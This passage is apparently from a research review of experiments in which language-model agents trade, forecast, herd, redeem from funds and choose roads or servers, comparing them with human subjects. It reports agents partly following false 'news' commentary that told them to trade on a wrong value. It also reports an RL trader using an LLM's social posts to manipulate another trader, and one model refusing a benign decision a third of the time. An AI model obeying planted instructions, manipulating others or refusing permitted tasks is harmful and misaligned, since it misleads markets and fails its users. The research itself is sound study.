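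Gemini-3-Flash may also have had help from its training data. It sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its instructions. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models those instructions and asked where they came from, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 all identified the original paper. Gemini-2.5-Flash could describe its main result, while Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing the experiment. All three models that stayed near 60 on their own could identify the paper or describe its result, so they might do worse in an unfamiliar market.

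That knowledge can't explain all of the models' behavior. The original experiment's main result was that bubbles form, so a model that repeated what it had read would not have forecast 60. None of the models guessed that the human bubbles had reached nearly 1,000 either. But the test doesn't show how much of Gemini-3-Flash's advantage came from reasoning about the other agents rather than from having an equation the others lacked.

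### Agents that know the price is too high

Ouyang and Sui let their agents buy and sell instead of only forecasting. Their market was nearly the same as Henning and colleagues' but had 20 periods. They told the agents in the instructions that a share was always worth exactly 14. After three practice periods, each agent had to check whether it had bought above that value and write itself a set of rules, which it could read and revise in every later period.

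Averaged over all 14 models, the price still rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back. The models differed greatly, even within the same family. By the measure in the first table, the typical gap from value was 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.2 for the later Llama 3.3 70B. It was 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But newer models didn't always stay closer to value. The gap was 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

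These results make the earlier evidence of calm markets look less reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had gaps of 0.7 and 0.9 in Henning and colleagues' market, but 4.3 and 5.3 in this one. The wording of the instructions, the practice periods or chance might explain the difference. A model that prices a share well in one experiment may not do so in another that looks almost the same.

The agents' forecasts depended heavily on recent prices. When the latest return was one percentage point higher, agents forecast a return over the next ten periods that was 0.4 to 0.6 points higher, although they had the information that the value was fixed. They also traded on these forecasts, which Ouyang and Sui contrast with research showing that human investors often change their portfolios surprisingly little when their expectations change. Such inertia may be a weakness in an investor, but it slows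 a bubble, and agents without it trade on mistaken forecasts right away.

Ouyang and Sui then had another language model score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 on each of 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above value, the score for knowingly buying an overvalued share to resell it was 0.21 higher than at other times, and the score for chasing momentum was 0.18 higher. These agents resemble Abreu and Brunnermeier's arbitrageurs, who know about a bubble and stay in it.

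The notes alone are weak evidence about what causes bubbles. An agent can hardly write about riding a bubble when there isn't one, so the score would rise with the price even if this thinking didn't cause the bubble. An agent's stated reasons may also not match its actions, as happened when the GPT-3.5 bubble ended.

### Changing the instructions

Changing how the agents reason and measuring the effect on price is a better test of cause. Ouyang and Sui wrote two instructions for each of the 20 kinds of reasoning, one encouraging it and one discouraging it, and gave every agent in a market the same instruction. The figures below appear to be average prices. Without any added instruction, the figure was 17.0.

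| Kind of reasoning | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era has made old valuations obsolete | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Chasing momentum | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Riding the bubble to resell later | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Considering when other traders will sell | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Disliking losses more than valuing equal gains | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Discouraging agents from riding the bubble cut overpricing roughly in half, from 3.0 to 1.4, while encouraging them to ride it raised overpricing to 8.0. However, most of the 20 instructions that discouraged a bias had no clear effect. Prices came closest to fundamental value when agents were encouraged to be loss-averse, which is itself a bias. Agents that avoid overpaying can therefore stabilize a market without reasoning better than other agents.

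Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading agents. Their experiment tests the easy case, in which every agent receives such an instruction. If only some agents received one, an agent that did not follow trends could miss profits that its rivals were making, and its owner would have a reason to remove the instruction. The inflaming instructions would also be as easy to add as the calming ones.

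In markets with two models, 12 copies of each, steadier agents often reduced the mispricing caused by bubble-prone ones. For example, the average squared gap in mixed markets that included GPT-4o Mini was about half of what it was when GPT-4o Mini traded alone. But in some pairings the mispricing was about as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone, so replacing half of a market's bubble-prone agents with steadier ones might not always help.

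Instructions can also determine whether an agent adapts. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated exchange that keeps a list of waiting orders, as real exchanges do, and gave each agent a role. One agent's entire role might be "You are a momentum trader who follows price trends." Some of the others were value investors, and some were market makers, who offer to buy slightly below the price and sell slightly above it. The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money, and whether bubbles formed depended on which roles were present.

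Saxena and colleagues' agents behaved differently from Lopez-Lira's because they had a goal, accurate forecasts, and a free choice of method, while Lopez-Lira's were given a method to follow. If an owner tells an agent to buy below an asset's value and sell above it, the agent may keep doing so throughout a bubble, much like the programmed trader that steadied some of the 2005 forecasting markets. An agent told to follow trends will be just as persistent. Friedman's argument that losses drive out destabilizing traders then applies to the owners, who have to notice the losses and rewrite the instructions.

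An agent given only a short instruction can still calculate what a share is worth. In one example, Lopez-Lira told an agent only that it was a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies. The price had started at $56, twice the share's value, and had dropped to $28 within one round. The agent did not know the value, so it calculated $28 from the expected dividend of $1.40 and the interest rate of 5%. With the price at $29, it offered 1,000 shares at $29.50. Offering to sell above value is the stabilizing speculation that Friedman described, though the price here was already close to value.

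Lopez-Lira also warns that agents with similar instructions or underlying models may trade alike. If so, who writes the instructions and how many agents share them could matter as much as the agents' capabilities.

### Learning from one round to the next

People produce fewer bubbles after trading in the same market two or three times, at least when cash is scarce. Most of these experiments don't test whether language-model agents learn in this way, because the agents start each market with no memory of earlier ones. The evidence that they learn within a market is mixed. Ouyang and Sui's agents wrote themselves rules after practicing, but many still overpaid. In Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets, the runs with turbulence throughout usually had several bubbles, so agents joined another bubble even though they could see an earlier crash in the price record.

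*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested learning over repeated rounds with the newer models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recreated a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith in which people learn quickly. Eleven buyers each have a different maximum price and eleven sellers each have a different minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25 on both sides. Each trader can trade one unit per round and knows only their own limit. At the equilibrium price of $2.00, six trades take place and the traders' combined gain is as large as possible.

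There were five rounds, and the agents could see every offer from the current and earlier rounds. The table shows how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00, and what share of the possible gain the traders achieved. The language model figures are averages over ten runs.

| Traders | Price gap, round 1 | Price gap, round 5 | Gains achieved, round 1 | Gains achieved, round 5 |
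|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |

The smallest model learned most, and its fifth round was about as good as the human traders' first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices were further from equilibrium at the end than at the start. GPT-5.4's prices moved closer to equilibrium, but its agents completed only two to four trades per round on average. Each held out for a better price, improving its offers by a cent at a time instead of accepting an existing one, and many ended the round without trading.

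No bubble can form in this market because nobody can resell what they buy. But it does test whether agents can bring a price to the right level without being told what that level is, which an agent would need to do to calm a market. Ross and colleagues' agents were good at bringing prices to the right level when they could see the value. In this market, the information was spread across 22 private limits, and the larger models bargained so hard that much of it was not reflected in the price.

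## Language models facing runs, herds and shared information

When each trader has only part of the information, as in the market with 22 private limits, traders can learn from one another's trades. But a trader who relies heavily enough on what others do stops acting on its own information. This is herding, and it lets a few early trades, right or wrong, set the direction for later traders. Agents may also move together because they fear being the last to get out, as in a bank run, or because they reason alike and read the same news.

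### Following other traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take one turn each, in random order. Each has a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Before every turn, all the traders state what they would do at the current price for each possible signal. Everyone then sees the resulting trade but not the signal behind it, and a computerized market maker adjusts the price.

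In one version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so the price reflects everything the trades reveal. After one purchase, the price rises from 50 to 70. A trader with a white signal should then value the asset at about 84, and one with a blue signal at 50, so traders do best by buying on white and selling on blue. This is true at every price, so herding is always a mistake.

In the other version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has received news, so it moves the price slowly. After four purchases and one sale, the price is only 62. A trader who takes those trades into account should value the asset at 96 with a white signal and 83 with a blue one. Buying is the best choice with either signal, so herding is profitable in this version.

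The table gives the percentage of decisions of each kind, averaged over four models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Decision | People, herding never pays | Models, herding never pays | People, herding can pay | Models, herding can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one color, don't trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Make the same trade on both colors | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
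| Don't trade on either color | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trade against the signal | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Making the same trade on both colors counts as herding only if it follows the majority of earlier trades. The models never herded, and the professionals rarely did. In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated that people herded in about 5% of decisions when herding was never profitable and 6% when it could be. Most of the gap between people and models comes from people declining to trade or trading against the crowd, so replacing these professionals with these models would remove only a little herding.

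The models avoided herding mainly by ignoring the other traders. In the example above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 on white and 30 on blue, as if nobody had traded yet. This can also make agents trade against the crowd when they shouldn't. After a run of sales lowered the price to about 16, one agent decided to buy even on a blue signal, because it still valued the asset at 30. It did not consider that the sales were evidence that the asset was worthless.

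### Telling the models when to herd

Hansen and Lee expected firms to tune their trading agents for profit, so they reran the experiment, this time telling the models explicitly whenever herding was the best choice and which trade to make. In the version where herding can be profitable, herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions, and average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0. One of the four models, Nova Pro, still never herded.

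Hansen and Lee changed the models' behavior by telling them the answer. Describing the agent as a professional trader trained to maximize profits, or as a robo-advisor programmed to maximize its payoff, made little difference. A real trading firm could not tell its agents the answer, because it would not know when the crowd was right. It might get a similar result by training agents on their profits, but the experiment did not test this.

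Herding also made further herding the best choice more often. Following the crowd would have been the best choice in 37% of decisions when the models ignored one another, compared with 82% when they followed the instructions, because their trades accumulated on one side.

To see how this behavior affects prices, Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trades each, with traders that behaved as the models or the people had. Prices settled at the asset's value when traders ignored the crowd, as the models did without guidance. Herding for profit, by agents that had been told when to do it, dampened most pricing errors but greatly amplified a few. The typical price reached the asset's value even sooner, and three-quarters of these markets ended within 0.13 of it, but the worst ended 99.99 away, close to the largest possible error. Such errors can start when the first two traders both get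 a misleading signal, which happens 9% of the time. Once purchases outnumber sales by two, the next trader does best to buy regardless of its own signal.

### A crowd with no price to restrain it

Newer models do herd in a different setting. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, agents saw 48 song titles one after another, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, each agent also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far.

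Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models, with eight separate groups of 720 agents for each way of showing the recommendation counts. They measured how far the agents' recommendations moved from those of agents who saw no counts. On average, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far as people's had when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when the most recommended songs came first. Different groups of the same model also made different songs popular. When the most recommended songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did, for all 13 models.

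More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B herded more than eight times as much as people did. The comparison is rough because people heard and downloaded the songs, while the models read lyrics.

In Hansen and Lee's market, each purchase raises the price, so late buyers pay more to follow the crowd. The song agents faced no such penalty for recommending a title that many others had already recommended. They also had little information to help them choose among 48 titles, while the traders had a signal whose accuracy they knew. Herding may therefore be a greater danger when language models rate products, news or one another's work than when they trade.

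How much models herd also depends on how the experiment describes the crowd. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reexamined a study in which a model read how many agents had chosen each answer to a question. Leading models identified this as a herding experiment. When the agents instead had to infer the others' opinions from a round-table discussion, herding fell significantly and sometimes vanished. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, nobody has yet applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

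### Leaving a fund before the others do

In a run, investors follow others because of what the others will do to them, even if they learn nothing from it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, studied this with a fund that has 50 investors, each holding one share. Twenty never leave. The other 30 decide at the same time whether to redeem their share for 1 now or stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it must sell in a hurry. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

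2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments.

If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2θ, which is more than 1 when θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 all redeem, staying pays 1.31θ, which is more than 1 when θ is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77). Investors should therefore redeem from a fund weaker than 0.5 and stay in one stronger than 0.76, whatever the others do. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both Nash equilibria, though the run is worse for everybody. At a strength of 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.20 if everyone stays and 0.79 if everyone else leaves.

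Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places with two kinds of agent. One was a simple reinforcement-learning program that estimated what redeeming and staying pay at each strength and updated its estimates after each of 500,000 rounds. The other was the language model DeepSeek R1, which read the rules and decided once, with no practice. Each investor was a separate copy with identical instructions.

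The reinforcement learners coordinated perfectly, all redeeming when the strength was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above. An investor who expected each of the others to flip a coin to decide would make the same choice.

The language models also made the right choice outside the middle range, but within it some redeemed and others stayed. Their arithmetic was almost perfect. At a strength of 0.6, for instance, they correctly calculated that staying is worthwhile if fewer than 20 others redeem, but they disagreed about how many would. Agents stayed if they expected everyone to choose the better outcome, and redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, gave each a 50% chance of leaving, or prepared for the worst. Sixty copies of a fixed program would all have switched roads in the traffic example, but these copies split even though Anand and colleagues had set the model's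 randomness to its minimum. Tiny numerical differences between runs were apparently enough to make their reasoning diverge.

### Learning too much from bad luck

Anand and colleagues then added default risk. Investors who stayed now received their share of a return of 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cared only about averages would behave the same way. The language models did. The reinforcement learners began to run from sound funds:

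| Strength of the fund | Reinforcement learners, no default risk | Reinforcement learners, default risk | Language models, with or without default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | All redeem | Nearly all redeem | Some redeem |
| 0.56 to 0.76 | All stay | Nearly all redeem | Some redeem |
| 0.76 to about 0.85 | All stay | Most redeem | All stay |
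| Above about 0.85 | All stay | Most stay | All stay |

The cause is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose the fund's strength is 0.8 and a program has correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average when everyone stays. Each default lowers its estimate by a tenth, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but the program meets each strength roughly 20,000 times. After such a streak, the program redeems and tries staying too rarely to discover its mistake. Each program that leaves also lowers the payoff of those that stay, which pushes them toward leaving. Dou and colleagues' trading programs stopped making large purchases for the same reason, though the result was a sluggish price rather than a run.

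If all 30 redeem at this strength, they get 1 each and the 20 who never leave also average 1, when everyone could have averaged 1.6.

Making defaults milder reduced runs. When investors in a defaulting fund still received 0.75, with the same average return, the learners stopped running from funds with a strength above 0.76. Slower learning, by contrast, only delayed the problem. At a strength of 0.8, the learners first learned to stay and later drifted back toward redeeming, so early testing would have missed the problem.

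The language models were the safer investors in funds that can default, as real funds can, because they never left when staying was the best choice whatever the others did. Without default risk, the reinforcement learners were safer in funds with a strength between 0.56 and 0.76, where they all stayed and some language models left. But this compares one language model that reasoned once with programs trained through thousands of defaults. Anand and colleagues leave open what happens when a language model also learns from repeated rounds. It might get better at predicting what the others will do, or it might leave more readily after defaults.

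The language models agreed with one another once they had slightly different information. Anand and colleagues hid the fund's strength and gave each investor a private estimate that could be off by up to 0.05. A branch of game theory called global games predicts that investors will redeem if their estimate is below a single threshold, here about 0.57. Every copy's reasoning assumed the others would use such a threshold, and their redemptions closely followed the prediction. The reinforcement learners redeemed more than predicted when the estimates were this imprecise.

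Wording also affected redemptions. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investing and left only the payoffs, more of the language models predicted that the others would cooperate, and fewer redeemed. They suspect that financial language makes the models more cautious. In a run, each redemption gives the remaining investors more reason to redeem, so an instruction meant to make each agent prudent could make the fund less safe.

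### Errors that don't average out

Agents can act alike because they reach the same conclusions, even if they don't observe or anticipate one another's actions. Ross and colleagues measured this by splitting each trade into a correcting part, proportional to the gap between value and price, and a residual, which is everything else. For example, if a model typically buys 1.15 shares per dollar of underpricing, the correcting part is 23 shares when a share worth $120 costs $100. If the model buys 25, the residual is 2.

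If the agents' residuals are unrelated, one agent's extra purchase tends to offset another's extra sale. Suppose there are N agents, each residual has variance σ², and the correlation between two agents' residuals averages ρ. The variance of the average residual comes from adding up all N² pairings of agents and dividing by N². N of these pair an agent with itself and contribute σ² each, and the other N(N − 1) contribute ρσ² each:

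[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term on the right shrinks as agents join. The second, ρσ², does not depend on N at all, so it is a floor that no number of agents can get below. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives:

| Agents | Variance if residuals were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
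|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0100 |

However many of these agents trade, their residuals cancel out no better than those of two independent traders. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 removes only a tenth of the variance, compared with 99% if the agents were independent.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 market situations. The correlation between two models' residuals rose with their average capability, which explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs, depending on the general capability test used. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. If that holds up, a regulator could not make a market safe just by requiring firms to buy from different suppliers.

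The evidence is thin, however. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and these aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per situation, which removes some of the randomness that would make single trades differ. And a residual need not be an error, since the situations varied in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views, and good traders might sensibly respond to these in the same way.

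This result is compatible with Hashemi and colleagues' finding that capable models herd less, though the two seem to conflict. A capable model may be less swayed by others' choices and still make the same choice, because it draws the same conclusion from the same facts. Economists call this spurious herding, and an exchange that saw only the orders could hardly tell it from real herding.

### When everyone reads the same news

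Agreement among agents is useful when they are right. In Ross and colleagues' market with noise traders, more language models brought the price closer to value when the models could see an estimate of that value. Ross and colleagues then also gave every agent eight pieces of commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed, the models still priced the share better than noise traders did, and every order pushed the price toward value.

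In another set of runs, all eight pieces falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The price then moved further from value as more language models joined. With no noise traders left, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price the right way fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

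The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. An agent that obeyed would have treated a share worth $120 as worth about $92 to $96, so a large error was almost built into the design. The experiment is therefore partly a test of whether models follow instructions presented as news. It had only three runs per condition, and Ross and colleagues did not test intermediate mixes, such as five false reports and three true ones. Agents may also be misled without explicit instructions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had shown them.

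Mixing models from different developers would not have helped much here, because it could reduce only the correlation that comes from a shared model, and every agent read the same false reports. The agents also behaved alike without false news, and Ross and colleagues traced much of this to the agents' identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Owners could avoid this by giving agents different amounts of money and different limits. Giving agents different sources of information would help with false news, but this is harder to arrange if they all search the same few websites.

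Hansen and Lee's traders were protected from this problem because each had its own signal, and the signals' errors were independent. Hansen and Lee warn in their revised paper that this protection would weaken if traders used AI to interpret the news, since they might all receive the same reading. A shared misreading occurred in one of their tests, which made red the good signal and green the bad one. The instructions explained this, but every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backward, buying on bad news and selling on good, even though the signals were still independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

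Someone may also create the false news on purpose. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The trader learned to use the posts to manipulate another trader that followed the feed's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50%. A manipulator could gain more when more agents read the same feed.

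## Language models sharing limited capacity

False news misled traders, but accurate news can also do harm when agents compete for a limited resource, such as road space or computing time, and all respond to it in the same way.

### A bar with sixty seats

The economist Brian Arthur, one of the creators of the Santa Fe market, posed the best-known version of this problem in 1994. Every Thursday, people decide separately whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Going is better than staying home unless the bar is too crowded. *Shedding light on El Farol* analyzes a version with 100 customers and 60 seats. No forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If all the customers expect 40 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 80, nobody goes.

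Arthur gave each simulated customer several rules for predicting a bar's attendance from recent weeks. According to *Econophysics* (2009), attendance then oscillates around the bar's capacity, apparently at random. Because the customers' forecasts differ, they don't all arrive together.

The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. *Physicists attempt to scale the ivory towers of finance* notes that with 101 agents, the best possible split is 50 to 51. Players in the usual version don't reach a Nash equilibrium. According to *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, this is because they act as "price takers", who ignore how their own choice affects the result, not because they learn from experience instead of deducing the answer.

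In experiments on a related task, people decide whether to enter a market with limited capacity. According to *The Coordination Gap* (2026), total entry comes close to the efficient level, even though individual choices remain hard to predict.

### Fifty drivers and a traffic report

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini a choice between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road, so it takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road. If p is one road's share, the average trip takes

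60 + 160(p − ½)²

minutes. Each agent knew the rules and its own road and travel time on the last five days. The instructions also asked it to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers varied only the daily traffic message:

| Daily message | Agents choosing yesterday's emptier road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 69% | 71 min |
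| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 min |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 min |

Without a message, the agents fell into the same two-day cycle as the simple learners in routing games. In one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 took the other. The next day, all 29 on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 on the same road. After that, nearly everyone changed roads every day. Fifty drivers choosing by coin flip would have averaged 60.8 minutes. These agents could read a travel history and reason about it, but that did not help them break the cycle.

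The tip worked well because about half the agents followed it, though the instructions did not set half as a target. Adding the previous day's travel times to the tip raised the share who followed it to 82% and the average trip to 80 minutes.

The warning stopped the daily switching but left nearly all the agents on one road. Each avoided the emptier road because it expected the others to rush there, so the rush never came. When 47 agents share a road and three use the other, an agent on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and could cut this to 26.4 by switching alone. Hardly any switched, and all ten groups remained in this pattern when the researchers continued the runs to day 100. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such reasons may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

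The agents also had the evidence to correct their forecast, since their own recent trips were slow every day. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning made it explicit that the emptier road was faster, but reduced the average travel time only from 95 minutes to 86.

When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, at least 96% of agents took the road they had been avoiding, so the average trip still took 94 to 100 minutes that day. It fell to around 70 minutes over the following days. One paraphrase of the warning produced the same jam as the original, while another produced a milder one, with an average trip of 83 minutes.

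### More reasoning and newer models

The warning had a smaller effect on two other models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the share of agents choosing the emptier road from 26% to 13% and lengthened the average trip by about 3 minutes. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share fell from 24% to 13% and the average trip lengthened by about 5 minutes. Both models had already tended to avoid the emptier road when they saw only the tip.

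Reasoning shortened GPT-5.4 mini's trips in runs with the warning. They averaged 70 minutes at a low reasoning setting and 75 at a medium one, compared with 92 in matching runs with reasoning off. The warning still lengthened trips in every comparison, but no group got stuck on one road.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna. Its groups never got stuck with reasoning off, but at the default medium setting they got stuck in all ten runs, five with the warning and five without. Trips averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone and 90 with the warning. The agents that didn't get the warning may have worked out its content themselves. In a sample of decisions made with the tip alone, 88% of Luna's reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. A more capable agent is more likely to anticipate other drivers' reactions without a prompt,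 but on these roads anticipating them caused the jam.

### Warning a few, and adding people

The warning shortened trips when only some agents received it. Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of 20 in which the remaining agents saw yesterday's travel times:

| Agents warned, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip | 71 min | 65 min | 69 min | 80 min | 95 min |

About 70% of the unwarned agents take the emptier road, which is too many, and about 4% of the warned agents do, which is far too few. Warning three agents in ten brings the overall share close to one half. To choose how many agents to warn, the sender would have to know both percentages in advance, and they differ between models.

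Human groups needed no such adjustment. Twelve groups of 20 people played for 40 days and averaged 62 minutes, both with the travel times and with the warning, the same as if everyone had chosen by coin flip. Of the 119 people who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 47 reported usually avoiding the faster-looking road because they expected others to take it, and 38 reported usually taking it. These habits roughly canceled out, and individuals kept to them, which may have kept the groups balanced without coordination. Ezaki and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't isolate this as the cause.

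They then mixed people and agents, all of whom received the warning:

| Group of 20 | Average trip, everyone | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, doing so 91% of the time in groups with 15 agents. As in Friedman's argument, they gained by correcting the imbalance and so made it smaller. But there were too few of them to eliminate it. With all 15 agents on one road, the average can't fall below 70 minutes even if five people always take the other. The agents' losses also didn't change how they chose. An owner might eventually notice that an agent averaged 80 minutes while people averaged 44, but the game doesn't remove agents that do badly.

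### A server that recovered

The warned drivers acted on a mistaken forecast. In a later study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the same researchers gave agents correct evidence instead. Sixteen agents each had to complete one job on one of two servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable.

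The agents' first obstacle was noticing that A had recovered. In a controlled test with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, agents given only the basic rules, or the rules and a reminder of them, never tried A in 1,152 decisions. A 69-word explanation that A might recover, combined with a more detailed status report, raised the share trying A to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku.

The second obstacle was sharing the recovered server. The researchers set up a final round with nine jobs left, of which A could complete six and B two, and showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. If all nine agents choose A, six jobs get done and B goes unused. When the other eight choose A, the ninth agent has a two-in-three chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. If each agent chose A with a probability of about 74%, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

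| Model | Jobs completed, no record | Record shared | Record and a private random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.3 | 6.0 | about 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | about 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.1 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 4.9 | 7.4 |

The record was very useful to Sol, whose agents rarely tried A without it. Luna's and Haiku's agents spread themselves over both servers when they had no record, because they were unsure about A. The record removed that uncertainty but created a new problem, as almost all of them then chose A. Gemini's agents used both servers but sent too many jobs to the smaller one. In a separate test with a smaller recovered server, sharing the record lowered Luna's completed jobs from 4.7 to 3.8.

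Sol's agents used their private numbers to split up, though they weren't told how to use them. Across 216 decisions in one test, they never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. To test whether the differences between agents' numbers mattered, Ezaki and colleagues compared groups in which all nine agents saw the same number with groups in which each saw a different one, using the same set of numbers overall. Sol completed 5.1 jobs with common numbers and 7.3 with different ones, while Gemini completed 5.5 and 7.3. Each model chose A about equally often in both arrangements, so the whole gain came from agents in the same group no longer choosing alike.

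Private numbers don't prevent crowding in every model, however. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored them, and Opus refused to answer a third of the time when given a number. Haiku spread out only when an explicit rule told agents with low numbers to choose B. Telling Haiku's agents that nine were competing had no effect. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs were left or when the agents could try again in another round.

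A seemingly minor software design choice can also determine whether agents move together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 17 agents move around a circle after reading about one another's positions, without asking them to synchronize. GPT-5.4 mini agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, while Claude agents did the reverse when each move was large.

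### What the simplest agents had been told

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the effect of sophistication depends on one number, the ratio of capacity to population. In each population, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The simplest population overloaded the resource least often when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, while the most sophisticated populations overloaded it least often when it could serve more.

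The simplest agents had an advantage that the title doesn't suggest. Johnson built them to request the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, which makes average demand equal to capacity. The other agents knew neither number, although outside code used the capacity to turn their forecasts of demand into decisions. A comparison with agents that know nothing and flip a fair coin shows how much the right rate is worth. The binomial formula gives these overload rates for seven agents:

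| Capacity | Requests at the right rate | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin flippers do worse than the simplest agents when capacity is below half the population and better when it is above half, the same crossover Johnson found. At a capacity of 1, the most sophisticated population caused an overload 91.5% of the time, close to the coin flippers' 94%. Its average demand stayed around three or four at higher capacities, which prevents overloads but leaves capacity idle. Much of the pattern could therefore arise without any intelligence. The experiment is better evidence that simple devices should be told the right rate than that intelligence is generally harmful.

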